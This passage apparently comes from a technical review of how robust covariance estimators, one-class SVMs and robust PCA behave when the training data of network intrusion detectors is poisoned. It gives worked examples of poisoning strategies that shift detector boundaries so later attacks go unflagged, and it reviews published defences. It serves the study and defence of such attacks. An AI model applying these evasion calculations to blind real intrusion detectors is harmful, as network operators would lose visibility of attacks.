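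The formula also describes the exact MCD, which FAST-MCD only approximates. The chance that a random start contains no poison is about (1 − ε)^(p + 1). This is 73% for two measurements and 10% poison, but about three in ten million for 41 links and 30% poison. Concentration steps can sometimes recover from a bad start, but they are not guaranteed to. A later algorithm, DetMCD, replaces the random starts with six fixed ones, including one based on rank correlations. Hubert and colleagues report that DetMCD is faster than FAST-MCD and less sensitive to poison concentrated at a single point. *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) adapts DetMCD to large datasets.

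The MCD selects tightly packed records, so an attacker can also exploit it by placing poison at the center of the data. Suppose that 30% of the records sit exactly at the mean of two Gaussian measurements. The reweighted MCD with α = 0.75 then underestimates the variances by more than half, and 18% of normal records raise alarms instead of 2.5%. With the ordinary covariance, only 7.6% would. In the simulations of *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026), the MCD similarly did worse than the proposed streaming estimators when the contamination was more compact than the normal data, though it did better when the contamination was widely spread.

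### When there are too many measurements

The MCD requires h to be greater than p, since otherwise every subset has a determinant of zero. In practice this means at least 2p records, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than 5p. Their solution for wider data is the minimum regularized covariance determinant (MRCD), which minimizes

det[ ρT + (1 − ρ)S ]

over subsets with covariance S. The target T is a fixed, invertible matrix, such as the identity, and ρ is its weight. The combined matrix is always invertible, even with fewer records than measurements, and the method performed well in simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions.

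The target matrix T makes the detector less sensitive to some attacks. Suppose that two standardized measurements normally track each other so closely that their difference, divided by √2, has a variance of 0.01. With ρ = 0.1 and the identity matrix as T, the regularized variance is 0.109. An attack that breaks this relationship then gets less than a third of the distance it would get without regularization.

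### Intrusion detectors with trimmed or robust covariance

An early example is *A Novel Anomaly Detection Scheme Based on Principal Component Classifier* (Shyu, Chen and colleagues, 2003), which discards the 0.5% of training records with the largest ordinary Mahalanobis distances and re-estimates the correlation matrix from the rest. It then computes the matrix's principal components and gives each record two scores. Each score is a partial Mahalanobis distance, the sum of some of the squared components, each divided by its variance. The first score uses the major components, which together explain about half the variance, and is sensitive to extreme values. The second uses the minor components, those with variances below 0.20, and is sensitive to broken correlations. The detector flags a record if either score exceeds its threshold, a quantile of the training scores.

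They used 34 numeric features from KDD Cup 1999, a public collection of labeled network connections. In each of five runs, they trained on 5,000 normal connections and tested on 92,279 normal connections and 39,674 attacks. The table gives the average share of attacks detected at two nominal false positive rates.

| Method | 1% false positives | 4% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component classifier | 98.9% | 99.2% |
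| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.03% | 98.7% |
| Nearest neighbor | 58.3% | 81.3% |
| Canberra distance | 4.1% | 6.1% |

The classifier's actual false positive rate at the 1% setting was 0.92%. At that setting, it caught only 41% of probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses, much lower than its average across all attacks. Probes had little effect on that average because they made up only 414 of the test attacks.

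Shyu and colleagues argued that trimming made the method suitable for training data containing attacks. But they trained only on normal connections, so their results do not test that claim, and masking makes it doubtful. A cluster containing 2% of the training set has a squared distance of at most 49. With 34 Gaussian features, the most distant 0.5% of normal records have squared distances above about 59. Trimming would therefore discard normal records and keep the entire cluster, and repeating it would not help. In *A novel unsupervised anomaly detection based on robust principal component classifier*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2006) replaced the ordinary principal components with ones that outliers affect less, and added the reconstruction error as a second signal.

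Later detectors use the MCD directly. *Bootstrap and MRCD Estimators in Hotelling's T2 Control Charts* (2024) puts FAST-MCD and MRCD estimates into a control chart that tracks the squared Mahalanobis distance of network traffic. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) includes Elliptic Envelope, a common software implementation of an MCD detector, in a comparison of five methods on a building-control network. All five trained on the same baseline traffic and faced six sets of attacks. Elliptic Envelope reached an F1 score of 0.99 on two of the sets but only 0.17 to 0.45 on the other four, where it missed between 69% and 87% of the attacks. Its average F1 was 0.52, against 0.86 for a one-class SVM, which can draw a more flexible boundary. The training traffic contained no planted poison, so the comparison shows how badly a single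 ellipsoid can fit normal traffic but says nothing about robustness. (Ozbek and colleagues also included an MCD detector in their contaminated water-treatment benchmark.)

Making only the mean robust is a smaller change than making the covariance robust too. *Enhanced intrusion detection through dual reduction and robust mean* (2025) reports an average of 6% fewer false positives and a 10% higher detection rate on the UNSW-NB15 traffic dataset. The system combines a robust mean with two feature-reduction methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the robust mean.

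### The √d problem

The center itself becomes harder to protect as the number of measurements, d, grows. The obvious way to estimate it is to take the median of each measurement separately. If 10% of the records are poisoned, each median of standard normal data can shift by 0.14, as in one dimension. A poisoned record can be extreme in every measurement at once, so the same 10% can shift all the medians, giving a total error of 0.14 × √d, or 2.8 for 400 measurements. In general, the error is of order ε√d, where ε is the poisoned fraction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all records, has the same weakness.

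Removing distant records and averaging the rest does not solve the problem either. In d dimensions, a typical standard normal record lies about √d from the mean, because many small deviations add up. With 400 measurements, an attacker can therefore place 10% of the records 20 units away in a single direction, shifting the mean by 2 units without making any record unusually distant. The Tukey median, which generalizes the median to higher dimensions, keeps the error to order ε by controlling the median in every direction, but computing it is intractable in high dimensions.

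The variance can reveal poison that shifts the mean. To shift the mean by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of the records must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance there. In the example, the variance along the poisoned direction rises from 1 to about 37. Poison scattered in random directions would not create such a peak, but its effects on the mean would mostly cancel out. An algorithm can therefore leave harmless poison in place and look only for records that shift the mean in the same direction.

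### Spectral filtering

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, turned this observation into an algorithm. Its basic version assumes that the clean data are Gaussian with the identity matrix I as their covariance, and that the operator knows ε. After removing records that are obviously too far away, it repeats these steps:

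1. Compute the mean m and covariance S of the remaining records.
2. Find the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1, and call the difference λ.
3. If λ is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), return m.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from m along v. Find a distance T for which the share of records beyond T + 3√(ελ) is larger than clean data would allow. The allowance is 8·exp(−T²/2) plus a small term for sampling error.
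5. Remove the records beyond that distance and start again.

Each round may discard some normal records, but the proof shows that it removes more poison than normal data, so the process ends with a mean close to the true one. The proof assumes an attacker who sees all the clean records and chooses a fraction ε of them to replace with arbitrary data. Even then, the error is at most of order ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of measurements, provided that ε is below a small constant. No method can do better than order ε, even with unlimited Gaussian data.

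The guarantee changes with the assumptions. The table leaves out constants, and its sample sizes also leave out logarithmic factors. The last column uses ε = 10% and d = 41, as for the Abilene links.

| Target and assumption | Order of the error | Order of the sample size | Abilene example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center; Gaussian-like tails, covariance I | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 4,100 |
| Center; variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε | 410 |
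| Covariance; Gaussian data | ε log(1/ε), relative to the true covariance | d²/ε² | 168,100 |

A week of Abilene data has 1,008 records, but the covariance guarantee would need on the order of three years of traffic, and normal behavior would change in that time. The algorithm would also have to examine fourth moments, which takes much more memory. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) gains speed by tolerating less poison. It is designed for ε well below 1/√d. With 400 measurements, 1/√d is 5%.

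In the first practical tests of the algorithm, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*) found that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative. They adjusted the threshold until the filter discarded roughly a fraction ε of the records. On synthetic Gaussian data with 10% noise and 100 to 400 dimensions, the filter's error then nearly matched that of the clean records' mean, while the errors of the geometric median and of simple pruning grew with the dimension. The tests used several fixed noise distributions that did not adapt to the filter.

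They also added noise to a 20-dimensional summary of the genes of 1,387 Europeans. The filter removed most of the noise, but it also removed the records of real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey, groups with few records in the data (only four for Turkey). A network detector trained this way could discard a rare but legitimate kind of traffic and later raise alarms about it.

Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an operator who does not know ε can run the algorithm for a range of values and use additional data to select among the results, which increases the error by at most a constant factor. The selection still relies on the assumed family of distributions.

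### Where network data break the assumptions

The basic filter's most troublesome assumption is that the covariance is known. Lakhina and colleagues found that link traffic varies most along the direction of the daily cycle. A filter designed for a variance of 1 in every direction would treat this cycle as a coordinated attack and start deleting the busiest and quietest hours. Rescaling the data first would help, but an attacker can poison the covariance used for the rescaling. The version that needs only an upper limit on the variance avoids this step, but its error grows with σ, and the daily cycle makes σ large.

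The independence assumption also fails, because consecutive ten-minute intervals resemble each other. The 1,008 intervals therefore hold less information than 1,008 independent records would, and the sample sizes in the theorems are too small for this data.

Traffic counts are skewed and never negative, and different kinds of activity form separate clusters. The chi-square cutoff and the MCD's consistency factor, however, assume Gaussian data. A single ellipsoid around two clusters also covers the empty space between them, so an attack that falls there can go undetected. *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) extends the regularized MCD to data that no ellipsoid fits well.

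Finally, both the MCD and the filter assume that most records are untouched, so neither guarantee covers chaff spread over every interval.

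## What the outlier-fraction setting in one-class SVMs guarantees

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can enclose normal data of almost any shape, not just ellipsoids. The operator chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, which limits the share of training records outside the boundary. *Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) notes that ν has to exceed the expected fraction of outliers, which the operator may not know. Even when ν is larger than the poisoned fraction ε, the detector can accept the poison as normal, so ν is not a breakdown point.

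### Two ways to draw the boundary

The one-class SVM of Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, maps each record x to a vector φ(x) in a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. It then looks for the hyperplane that separates most of the mapped records from the origin by the widest margin. For n training records, the problem is

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

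subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w sets the direction of the hyperplane and ρ is the alarm threshold. The slack ξᵢ measures how far record i falls short of the threshold. A new record x raises an alarm when its score, ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, is below ρ.

In practice, software usually solves the dual problem, which gives each training record a weight αᵢ:

minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1

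The kernel k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), computed directly from the two records. The solution is w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), so the score of x is Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of its similarities to the training records. Only the records with positive weight, called support vectors, directly affect the score.

The method of Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, encloses the mapped records in a small sphere with center a and radius R. Chang, Lee and Lin write the problem as

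minimize R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

with the dual

maximize Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ αᵢ = 1

The center is a = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Setting C = 1/(νn) gives the same limit on each weight as in the one-class SVM.

Support vector data description (SVDD) and the one-class SVM give the same result when k(x, x) is the same for every record. This holds for the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where k(x, x) is always 1. The first sum in the SVDD dual is then constant, so both problems have the same solution. The boundaries also match, because the squared distance from the SVDD center a, ‖φ(x) − a‖² = 1 − 2⟨a, φ(x)⟩ + ‖a‖², is large exactly when the one-class SVM's score is low. With a linear kernel, k(x, y) = xᵀy, the two methods generally differ.

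### Proof of the ν-property

The ν-property has two parts: at most a share ν of the training records lie outside the boundary, and at least a share ν are support vectors. To prove it, let βᵢ ≥ 0 be the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0. Setting the derivative with respect to ξᵢ to zero gives

αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn)

and at the optimum βᵢξᵢ = 0. A record outside the boundary has ξᵢ > 0, so βᵢ = 0 and αᵢ = 1/(νn), the largest weight allowed. Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn records can be outside. And since no record can have more than 1/(νn), at least νn records must have some weight. With a Gaussian kernel and a large sample from a continuous distribution, both shares approach ν.

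The proof does not depend on where the records came from, so it also holds for poisoned data. This gives some protection against an attacker who wants to cause false alarms. Even if every rejected record is clean, the detector rejects at most ν/(1 − ε) of the clean training records. With ν = 2.5% and 30% poison, that is 3.6%. In the earlier example, the same amount of poison at the center of the data raised the MCD detector's false positive rate to 18%. The one-class SVM's false positive rate may be somewhat higher on new normal records than on the training records, especially with a narrow kernel, which fits the boundary tightly around the training set.

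The same limit helps an attacker who wants to hide an attack. If ε is larger than ν, the detector cannot reject all the poison. With 10% poison and ν = 5%, at least half of the poison must be inside the boundary.

### Rejected records carry the most weight

A rejected record still helps to determine w or the center a, and the proof shows that it has the maximum weight, although Tax and Duin's abstract describes their method as robust against outliers in the training set. A robust estimator such as the MCD gives distant records no weight.

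If a fraction ε of the n training records is poisoned, each of those εn records has a weight of at most 1/(νn). Their total weight can therefore reach ε/ν, or 1 if ε is larger than ν. With ε = 10% and ν = 15%, the poisoned records can have two thirds of the total weight.

Schölkopf et al. prove a limited form of robustness, in which small movements of a rejected record parallel to the hyperplane's normal vector w leave the hyperplane unchanged. The result does not cover an attacker who adds new records or moves existing ones in other directions.

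The table shows how ν affects a detector whose training data is 10% poisoned. The false positive rates assume that the detector rejects exactly a fraction ν of the training records and that new normal records resemble the clean training records.

| ν | Largest weight the poison can hold | False positive rate if all poison is rejected | False positive rate if all poison is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
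| 5% | 100% | not possible | 5.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 67% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 30% | 33% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 44.4% | 55.6% |

If ν is too low, a small group of records can control the boundary. Raising ν spreads the weight more evenly but causes more false alarms. At ν = 1, every record has a weight of 1/n, so poison that makes up 10% of the records has only 10% of the weight. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is then a kernel density estimate (or Parzen window estimate), and the accompanying threshold is useless because it can reject almost everything. An operator could keep the scores and choose a separate threshold, but would also have to protect that threshold from poison.

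### A distant record and a compact cluster

With a linear kernel, one distant record can move the SVDD center as far as the attacker likes. Solving the SVDD dual amounts to choosing weights that maximize the weighted variance of the data, so records far from the center get more weight.

Suppose 999 training records follow a standard normal distribution, one poisoned record has the value 10,000, and ν = 5%. The poisoned record gets the maximum weight any record can have, 1/50, which moves the center by about 10,000/50 = 200. The sphere (here an interval) must still contain at least 95% of the records, so it has to extend back to the normal data.

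| | Clean training data | One record at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 0 | 198 |
| Lower alarm limit | −1.96 | −1.65 |
| Upper alarm limit | 1.96 | 398 |

The detector rejects the poisoned record but raises no alarm for a later attack with a value of 300. In this setting, SVDD has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the mean.

A Gaussian kernel removes this weakness. Every φ(x) has length 1, so the center stays within the unit ball in feature space. No amount of poisoned data can move it infinitely far, so by the usual definition it has no breakdown point. A single record far from the others adds at most 1/(νn) to the score at its own position and almost nothing elsewhere.

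A compact cluster can still make the detector accept an attack. Suppose the poisoned records are all identical and far from the normal data, and suppose the detector rejects them. They then carry their maximum total weight, ε/ν, and since each has a similarity of 1 to the others, that is also their score. The normal records hold the remaining weight, so none of them can score above 1 − ε/ν. The detector accepts at least some normal records, so the threshold cannot be higher than this either. Rejected poison must score below the threshold, which requires

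ε/ν < 1 − ε/ν, or ε < ν/2

The detector therefore accepts the cluster, and any later attack identical to it, whenever ε is at least half of ν. At ν = 15%, poison making up 7.5% of the data is enough. Less is often enough, because the weight on normal records is spread over a wider region, which lowers the threshold. The attacker can also vary the poisoned records slightly so that the detector accepts small variations of the later attack.

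Castellanos and Mozharovskyi demonstrated the problem using less concentrated poison. They drew 200 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution centered at (−1, −1) and replaced 10% of them with points from an equally wide distribution centered at (2, 2). They trained a one-class SVM with ν = 0.15 and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1. Although ν was higher than the true contamination rate, the detector gave high scores to the contaminating cluster and fairly good scores to the gap between the two clusters, so it would classify new points in the contaminated area as normal. They used one simulated dataset and did not report error rates, but the result agrees with the weight calculation.

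Their alternative trains an ordinary two-class SVM for each record it scores, with that record on one side and the whole training set on the other. If the record is hard to separate, it must be near the middle of the data. On the same 200 points, the area with the highest scores contained most of the genuine cluster and left out most of the contamination. The method also had a higher AUC than the one-class SVM on seven of nine public outlier-detection datasets. Its main drawback is speed, since every new record requires another optimization.

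### When the true fraction is known

In *Robust One-Class Kernel Spectral Regression*, Arashloo and Kittler (2019) tested whether telling the learner the number of outliers helps. They trained detectors on images of one person's face, one handwritten digit or one object, mixed with images of other people, digits or objects. The contamination ranged from 10% to 50%. They ran SVDD and two versions of their own method, each with and without the true number of outliers. The table gives the AUC in percent, averaged over ten random splits of the data and all contamination levels.

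| Method | Number of outliers supplied | Faces | Digits | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVDD | No | 93.84 | 82.31 | 94.93 |
| SVDD | Yes | 93.51 | 77.53 | 97.52 |
| Regression, Tikhonov penalty | No | 96.80 | 87.06 | 99.34 |
| Regression, Tikhonov penalty | Yes | 97.17 | 88.75 | 99.52 |
| Regression, sparse solution | No | 95.78 | 83.77 | 97.37 |
| Regression, sparse solution | Yes | 96.40 | 89.80 | 99.33 |

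Knowing the number of outliers improved SVDD's results on the objects, made them clearly worse on the digits, and hardly affected them on the faces. It helped both versions of the regression method on all three datasets. That method fits a function whose target value is 1 for normal records. Given the number of outliers, it repeatedly selects that number of the worst-fitting records and changes their target to 0, so they become examples of what to reject. SVDD has no comparable step, and the records it rejects still influence the position of the center, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

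The experiment uses AUC, so it tests how well the detectors rank records, not whether ν gives a suitable number of alarms. The datasets were also small (the digit experiments used 50 normal training images), and the contamination was random.

In a related experiment that did not use the true number of outliers, a kernel density estimate did better than SVDD on the objects (99.93 against 94.63), slightly better on the faces, and almost as well on the digits. So SVDD's uneven weights brought little benefit on contaminated data, although the two methods may have used different kernel widths.

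### Limiting the loss

Another repair is to stop the most distant records from influencing the fit. In the ordinary SVM problem, the penalty on a record grows in proportion to its slack ξ, without limit. A bounded loss stops growing at some point. The ramp loss, min{1, ξ}, is constant once ξ reaches 1, so moving an outlier further away after that has no more effect on the fit.

Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda's *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) analyzes a version of this idea for two-class SVMs, which learn from labeled examples. Their robust (ν, μ)-SVM adds a setting μ, smaller than ν, that caps the share of training examples the learner can ignore. An indicator ηᵢ multiplies each example's loss and is 0 for ignored examples and 1 for the rest. The learner chooses the indicators together with the boundary, so it ignores the examples that the boundary fits worst.

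The breakdown point provably equals μ if ν and μ satisfy certain simple inequalities, and is strictly lower if they do not. It also depends partly on whether the kernel is bounded. ν alone does not give this kind of guarantee, but the theorem covers classifiers and does not automatically carry over to anomaly detectors. A classifier has labels showing which side of the boundary each example should be on, while a one-class SVM has to presume that every training record is normal.

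The η one-class SVM applies the same device to unlabeled data. It multiplies each record's slack by a factor ηᵢ between 0 and 1 and requires the factors to add up to at least a chosen minimum, so that the learner cannot ignore every record. For SVDD with one record at 10,000, ignoring the worst 1% of records brings the upper alarm limit back from 398 to about 2.

A compact cluster is harder to remove this way. The problem is no longer convex, so Kanamori and colleagues' algorithm alternates between fitting the boundary and dropping the worst-fitting examples. It reaches a solution that further steps do not improve, though not necessarily the best one. If a one-class version starts from an ordinary fit that already accepts the poisoned cluster, the poisoned records have zero slack, so the algorithm keeps them and drops normal records from the edge of the data. A bounded loss therefore protects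 against records that the detector rejects, but poisoned records that it accepts may be more dangerous.

### Tests against deliberate poisoning

Ozbek and colleagues found the one-class SVM's performance stable on contaminated water-treatment data, but that contamination was not designed to defeat it. In *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022) tested the method against an attacker who knows the model and chooses which attack records to add to the training set. Their detector monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and represents each trace by how often each call occurs. They tested it on a public set of Linux server traces and on traces from two databases.

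Adding the attack traces furthest from the detector's boundary did the most damage. With fewer than one poisoned trace for every ten normal ones, accuracy could fall to 0.5, no better than guessing because half of the test traces were attacks. Adding the traces nearest to the boundary did little harm until the amount of poison passed a threshold, which varied between programs and attacks. A more elaborate optimization attack gave erratic results and was less effective than expected.

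The test probably exaggerates how well the poison hides new attacks. The "add user" attack type has only 91 traces. The stated split would put 83 of them in the test set, leaving 8, but even the lowest level of poisoning requires 37. Some test attacks were therefore probably copies of poisoned training traces. The results are still relevant to an attacker who plans to repeat the same attack.

Zhang and colleagues protected the detector by removing suspicious traces before training. They used DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds regions where records have many close neighbors, and deleted every trace outside those regions. For the "add user" attack, accuracy returned to 0.84, against 0.85 without poison, and stayed there as the amount of poison increased. The results depended on the distance measure. Manhattan distance gave an accuracy of only about 0.76, and two of the six measures worked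 poorly.

The filter required 100 neighbors for a dense region. One of the database experiments had about 223 normal training traces and at most 45 poisoned ones, so the poison could not form a dense region of its own. If a larger cluster formed one, the procedure would stop and ask an expert to inspect it. This is sensible, but legitimate data with two kinds of normal activity would also trigger it. The filter does not change the learner, so poison close enough to normal traces to pass the filter still gets the usual weight.

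*Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Weerasinghe, 2019) instead changes the representation of the data. The defense draws many random projections to fewer dimensions and keeps the one that makes the training set most compact relative to its distance from the origin. It then applies a cosine transformation that approximates a Gaussian kernel and trains a linear one-class SVM on the result. The randomness also makes it harder for an attacker to predict which projection the detector uses.

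He tested the defense on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). He treated one class of image as normal and another as the anomaly. Disguised anomalies made up 5% of the training set, and ν stayed fixed throughout. Each cell in the table gives the false negative rate without the defense, followed by the rate with it.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
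|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7%, 7.9% | 21.0%, 21.2% | 29.0%, 28.1% |
| Moves anomalies toward normal data | 69.4%, 65.3% | 97.0%, 83.5% | 90.0%, 79.0% |
| Maximizes the learner's error | 76.7%, 67.5% | 81.4%, 72.3% | 86.3%, 75.0% |
| Changes one feature at a time | 79.7%, 76.7% | 86.2%, 78.4% | 91.2%, 84.5% |

The defense hardly reduces performance on clean data and helps in all nine attacked cases, but the detector still misses between 65% and 85% of the anomalies. The anomalies in the test set were also disguised, which explains some of these misses. In a separate comparison on disguised test anomalies, training on poisoned data instead of clean data lowered the F-score by at most about 1%, so most of the damage may come from the disguise.

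Weerasinghe also simulated a radio network in which a few rogue transmitters imitate civilian traffic. Judging by the payoffs he reports, the undefended detector missed all the rogue transmitters under the strongest attack, while the defended one missed 40% of them when it kept 40% of the original dimensions. Under a slightly weaker attack, both missed 45%.

His theoretical argument for the defense is weaker than these results. It shows that the weight vector learned from clean data is at most 1.5√r longer than the one learned from poisoned data, where r is the number of dimensions after projection. But each of the r entries in the clean vector is a weighted average of cosines, so the vector's length never exceeds √r. The bound therefore holds whatever the attacker does, and is no evidence that the projection reduces the effect of poison.

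## Separating normal traffic from anomalies in recorded network data

Network recordings contain outages, scans and sudden surges that can distort the PCA subspace detector even when nobody is trying to poison it. One remedy is to separate rare anomalies from the regular training data and build the model from the regular data alone. This works well when anomalies are brief, but it can misclassify long-lasting chaff as normal traffic.

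### Accidental contamination of the PCA detector

Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran the detector on a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, which connects research networks in 30 European countries. They used entropy, a measure of how evenly the traffic was spread over addresses and ports, instead of traffic volume. They inspected alarms by hand to decide which were false. Their false positive rate appears to be the share of alarms that were false, not the share of normal intervals that raised an alarm.

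The results depended heavily on K, the number of components that count as normal. With Geant's traffic grouped by the router where it entered, the false positive rate varied between 3.1% and 15.8% for K from 2 to 6. With the traffic grouped by input link, it rose from 9.2% at K = 6 to 31.6% at K = 8. The three-sigma rule that Lakhina and colleagues used to choose K gave poor values. On Geant's routers it gave K = 2, where the false positive rate was three times that of the best choice. On Abilene's routers it gave K = 0, which leaves no normal subspace. The rule stops at the first component with a large spike, so an anomaly that causes a spike in an early component also distorts the choice of K.

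A separate Geant recording contained several outages on November 15, 2005. During the first, 75 of the 77 input links carried no packets, but the detector raised alarms for fewer than 13% of the links. Ringberg and colleagues concluded that the outages had added so much variance that PCA treated them as normal. This explanation is plausible, but they did not report testing it directly by refitting the model without the outages. They also could not measure the false negative rate, because they looked for anomalies only among the detector's alarms. They recommended removing large anomalies before training, but warned that medium-sized ones could escape a coarse filter and still distort the model.

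Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, thought this explanation missed the main problem. Any detector of this type misses anomalies that its model can reproduce, so they wanted to know why PCA's model was poor. They studied three weeks of traffic on one link of the Swiss provider SWITCH, using 28 measurements every 15 minutes, and fitted the model to the first two days. Through visual inspection and searches of the traffic records, they found 28 anomalies in UDP traffic and 73 in TCP traffic, the two main types.

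They traced much of the trouble to correlation over time. The Q-statistic assumes that the residual's components are independent, but ordinary PCA ignores correlation between successive intervals, and the residuals were strongly correlated. A rescaled version of the detector's score should have averaged 0 on the training data but averaged 10.58.

Their solution was the Karhunen-Loève expansion, which here means applying PCA to blocks of N consecutive intervals. With N = 3, each record holds 84 numbers instead of 28, and the components can represent patterns over time. The table gives results for UDP traffic.

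| Preparation of the data | N | Anomalies detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% | 49% |
| Mean and weekly pattern removed | 1 | over 95% | 22% |
| Mean removed | 3 | 97% | 16% |
| Mean and weekly pattern removed | 2 | 100% | 15% |
| Mean and weekly pattern removed | 2 | 93% | under 7% |

Removing the mean greatly improved results by itself, so the longer blocks explain only part of the fall from 49% to 16%. Even 15% would mean about 14 false alarms a day. Over the full three weeks, performance fell again at N = 4, probably because larger models are more sensitive to gradual changes in traffic.

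The two explanations are compatible, since a detector can have both correlated residuals and a contaminated subspace. Neither study varied the amount of contamination to separate the two effects. Modeling time better also does not limit the influence of a bad record.

### Low-rank plus sparse decomposition

Lakhina and colleagues had found that a few components capture most of the variation in link traffic. A matrix built from r components has rank r, so the table of normal traffic should have low rank. If anomalies are rare and brief, they should fill only a few cells of the table, which makes them sparse. This suggests writing the traffic table Y as

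Y = L + S

where L is low-rank normal traffic and S is a mostly empty table of anomalies. The most direct way to find them is to solve

minimize rank(L) + λ‖S‖₀ subject to L + S = Y

where ‖S‖₀ is the number of nonzero cells in S, and λ sets the price of each one. This problem is computationally intractable in general. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, replaced it with a convex problem called principal component pursuit (PCP):

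minimize ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = Y

The nuclear norm ‖L‖\* is the sum of L's singular values, which measure the strength of its components. The ℓ₁ norm ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. For a table with n₁ rows and n₂ columns, the usual choice is λ = 1/√max(n₁, n₂). A week of Abilene traffic has 1,008 rows, so λ is about 0.03.

Unlike ordinary PCA, PCP does not need K in advance. It also isolates the anomalies, which PCA-GRID, the algorithm in ANTIDOTE, does not.

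Candès and colleagues solved the problem by updating L and S in turn. A third table Z keeps track of the remaining mismatch, and a number τ controls the step size:

1. Set S and Z to zero. Set 1/τ to four times the average absolute value in Y.
2. Find the singular values of Y − S + Z/τ, reduce each by 1/τ, and set any that become negative to zero. Rebuild the table from what remains. This is the new L.
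3. Move every cell of Y − L + Z/τ towards zero by λ/τ, stopping at zero. This is the new S.
4. Add τ(Y − L − S) to Z.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until L + S matches Y almost exactly.

Step 2 removes weak components and step 3 removes small anomalies.

### A four-by-four example

Suppose four links each carry 10 units of traffic in each of four intervals. The table of traffic by link and interval has rank 1, and its only nonzero singular value is 40. An anomaly then adds 20 units to link A in the first interval. Because the table has four rows and four columns, λ = ½.

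For the true split, the objective is 40 for L plus ½ × 20 = 10 for S, a total of 50. Putting everything in L would give two singular values, 47.3 and 12.7, and a higher total of 60. In the first pass of the algorithm, 1/τ is 45, so step 2 reduces the larger singular value to 2.3 and the smaller one to zero. Step 3 then leaves one nonzero cell in S, where the anomaly is, with a value of 6.3. Later passes raise it to 20.

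The result changes when the extra traffic lasts longer. The last column of the table is based on every possible split, not just the two whose costs are shown.

| Intervals with extra traffic on A | Cost of true split | Cost with everything in L | Cheapest split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | True split |
| 2 | 60 | 67.7 | True split |
| 3 | 70 | 72.1 | True split |
| 4 | 80 | 69.3 | Everything in L |

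When the extra traffic is present in all four intervals, every row is (30, 10, 10, 10). The table still has rank 1, and PCP classifies all of it as normal.

Suppose the operator uses the single component of L as the model of normal traffic, without subtracting averages. A later attack that raises A to 30 leaves no residual, whereas a model trained on clean data would give a residual of length 17.3. If the extra traffic stops, ordinary traffic leaves a residual of 10 and may raise an alarm.

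### When the split is provably correct

Candès and colleagues proved that PCP recovers L and S exactly, with high probability, under three conditions:

- The components of L are spread over many intervals and links. A parameter μ measures this. It equals 1 at best and grows as the components become more concentrated.
- The rank of L is at most ρᵣ · n₂ / (μ · log² n₁), where n₁ is the larger dimension and ρᵣ is an unspecified constant.
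- The nonzero cells of S make up at most a fixed fraction of the table, and their locations are random.

The anomalies can have any size and sign. The theorem limits the number of corrupted cells rather than corrupted records, so unlike a breakdown point, it allows poison in every interval as long as the poison touches few enough cells.

Backbone traffic fits these conditions poorly. For a week of Abilene data, n₂/log² n₁ is 41/47.8, or 0.86. Even with μ = 1, the theorem covers a rank of four only if ρᵣ is at least 4.7, but the proof relies on making ρᵣ small. In simulations, PCP recovered square matrices with 500 to 3,000 rows almost perfectly when the rank was 5% of the number of rows and 10% of the cells were corrupt, but those matrices were far wider than a 41-link table.

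The assumption that errors occur at random locations is even less realistic, because an attacker chooses where to send chaff. Candès and colleagues point out that if all the errors are in one column, it may be impossible to separate them from L.

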